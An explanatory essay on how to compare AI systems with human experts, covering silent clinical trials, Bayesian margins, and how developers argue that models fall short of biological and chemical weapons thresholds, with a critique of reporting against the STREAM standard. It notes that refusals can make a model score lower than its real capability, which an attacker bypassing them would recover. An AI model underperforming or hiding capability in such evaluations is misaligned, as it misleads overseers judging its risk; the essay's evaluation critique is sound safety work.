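Researchers can test a clinical AI in a silent trial, in which it works on live cases in the setting where doctors would eventually use it, but the staff treating the patients don't see its output. The cases are new, so the AI can't have trained on them, and the doctors can't copy its answers. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review of such trials that found that methods varied hugely, some researchers measured things of no clinical use, and no formal guidelines exist. A project called CANAIRI is now writing guidelines.

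A silent trial, in which doctors don't see the AI's output, can't show how they would respond to its advice or whether patients would do better. It can also leave some correct diagnoses unknown. If the AI flags a shadow that the doctor ignored, nobody orders the biopsy that would show whether the flag was correct.

Bayesian analysts report the probability that the AI is within the margin, which is closer to what a head teacher wants to know. Suppose again that the AI gets 88 of 100 cases right and the experts get 90 of another 100. If the analysts start with no opinion about the difference, the probability that the AI is at most five points worse than the experts is about 75%, well below the 97.5% the usual rule requires.

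Analysts can also start from what they know about the previous model. They then need fewer cases, but their assumptions can strongly affect the result. If they initially expect the new model to equal the experts, with a standard deviation of two points, the same 200 answers give a probability of 99.5%. They should also report the probability calculated without that prior expectation. Neither calculation corrects for careless grading or a weak comparator.

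### When the claim is that AI falls short

Developers sometimes want a model to perform worse than experts. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports that the model was worse than a human professional at carrying out complete cyberattacks, although it scored far above expert baselines in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* places a model for biological research above the company's High threshold for biological and chemical capability but below its Critical one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new biological and chemical weapons.

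In these cases the costly mistake is to call a dangerous model harmless, so testers should presume that the model is as good as the experts until the data rule it out. Let Δ now stand for the smallest shortfall that would be reassuring:

- Null hypothesis: *E* − *A* ≤ Δ. The model matches or beats the experts, or falls short by too little to reassure anyone.
- Alternative hypothesis: *E* − *A* > Δ. The model falls short by more than that.

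The developer can claim a shortfall only if the whole 95% interval for the model minus the experts lies below −Δ. Suppose that experts succeed at 60% of the tasks in a test and the model at 40%, and that a shortfall of ten points would be reassuring:

| Tasks on each side | Difference in points (95% interval) | Reassuring? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −20 (−41 to +1) | No |
| 400 | −20 (−27 to −13) | Yes |

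With 40 tasks, the safety team could truthfully report that the model scored 20 points below the experts, and the sales team that the difference was not statistically significant. The data don't establish that the model is safely below expert level or that it matches the experts. Even if the model were exactly as good as the experts, about one in five tests of this size would show it at least ten points behind.

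A carelessly run test can also mislead. Careless grading narrows the gap between model and experts, which makes a shortfall harder to show, but careless prompting, missing tools and refusals all widen it. If experts score 60% and a model could do 55% of the tasks but refuses a quarter of them, it scores about 41%, and its shortfall grows from 5 points to 19. An attacker who bypasses the refusals would still have a model that can do 55% of the tasks.

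Tests that are too easy can also mislead by hiding progress. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on the virology test, the same as its predecessor, o1, on questions that asked for a single correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that when SecureBio required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

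A model that really is worse than a virologist may still be unsafe because it can help a novice. Kulveit and colleagues therefore count tests of dangerous capabilities as tests of a human-AI team. Models also now clearly exceed experts on most of the public multiple-choice benchmarks for biological risk, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, after mostly scoring below them in early 2023.

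### What STREAM asks about the humans

*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets a minimum and a full-credit level for each item that developers should report. For a human baseline, the minimum includes the participants' fields, their education or experience, the time allowed and the resources available. Full credit also requires the recruitment method, a measure of the scores' uncertainty, the incentives and the time participants spent. Developers must include all this in their report, even if another organisation tested the participants.

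The standard also calls for a statement of which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion. It discourages judging a model only against earlier models, because each may look like a small step while the absolute level of capability becomes alarming.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports missed the same seven of the 23 criteria. None stated concretely what would falsify its conclusions, and none fully described how the testers had tried to elicit the model's best performance. The Gemini report left out human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini outperformed the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the humans had taken a harder version of the virology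 test.

### One 2026 system card against the standard

Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 is a good test case because the model's system card includes a human baseline. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, gave 57 people measurements of some RNA sequences and asked them to predict the scores of others and design new ones that should score highly.

| What STREAM asks for | What the system card gives for the RNA task | Met? |
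|---|---|---|
| Number, expertise and recruitment of the people | 57, from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology; no degrees, experience or recruitment method | Partly |
| Human scores, uncertainty and differences from the AI's test | Percentiles and top score, without intervals in the text; a warning that runs with earlier attempts to learn from are not comparable | Partly |
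| Time, tools and incentives | At most two to three hours; tools and incentives not described | Partly |
| Results that would rule the capability in or out | Two benchmarks, the 75th percentile and the top person, but neither settles the question | Partly |
| Evidence that would overturn the conclusion | A list of disqualifying weaknesses, with no threshold | No |
| Version of the model | The final one | Yes |

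Anthropic concludes that the model matches the top human performers on this task. The other automated test for CB-2, on the protein shells of viruses, has no human baseline. The card gives no reason for this, though it does compare the model with a standard piece of software.

The claim of a shortfall therefore rests mainly on expert red teaming, which STREAM's first version doesn't cover. Specialists tried to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and the biologists' median was 2. Nobody gave it a 4. But if none of ten experts gives a model the top rating, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such experts who would do so reaches 31%. With three experts, it reaches 71%.

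In another exercise, five PhD biologists each worked with a specialist in language models on a plan to protect crops from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the two plant-disease specialists' plans from the three generalists' plans. Five teams are too few to establish that the model closes the gap between generalists and specialists, but under the right null hypothesis, the developer has to show that the gap remains.

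The best evidence for Anthropic's conclusion is the specific faults that reviewers found. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, some yield figures turned out to be guesses, and the model returned the same design however they phrased the request. A specialist with rare expertise would be unlikely to make those mistakes. But the red teamers mostly used an earlier version without safeguards. Anthropic suspects the faults were worse in that version, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. It had already described its verdict on the previous model, Mythos 5, as much less clear than its verdicts on earlier models.

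An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the small number of experts and the lack of any disclosed check by a third party. It also suspects that the RNA task understates the model, since it estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. (At the prices it quotes, the ratio is nearer six to fifteen.)

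Anthropic already puts the burden of proof in the right place for the lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. It says nobody can be fully confident whether a model crosses that threshold, and it applies the safeguards as if Mythos 5.1 did.
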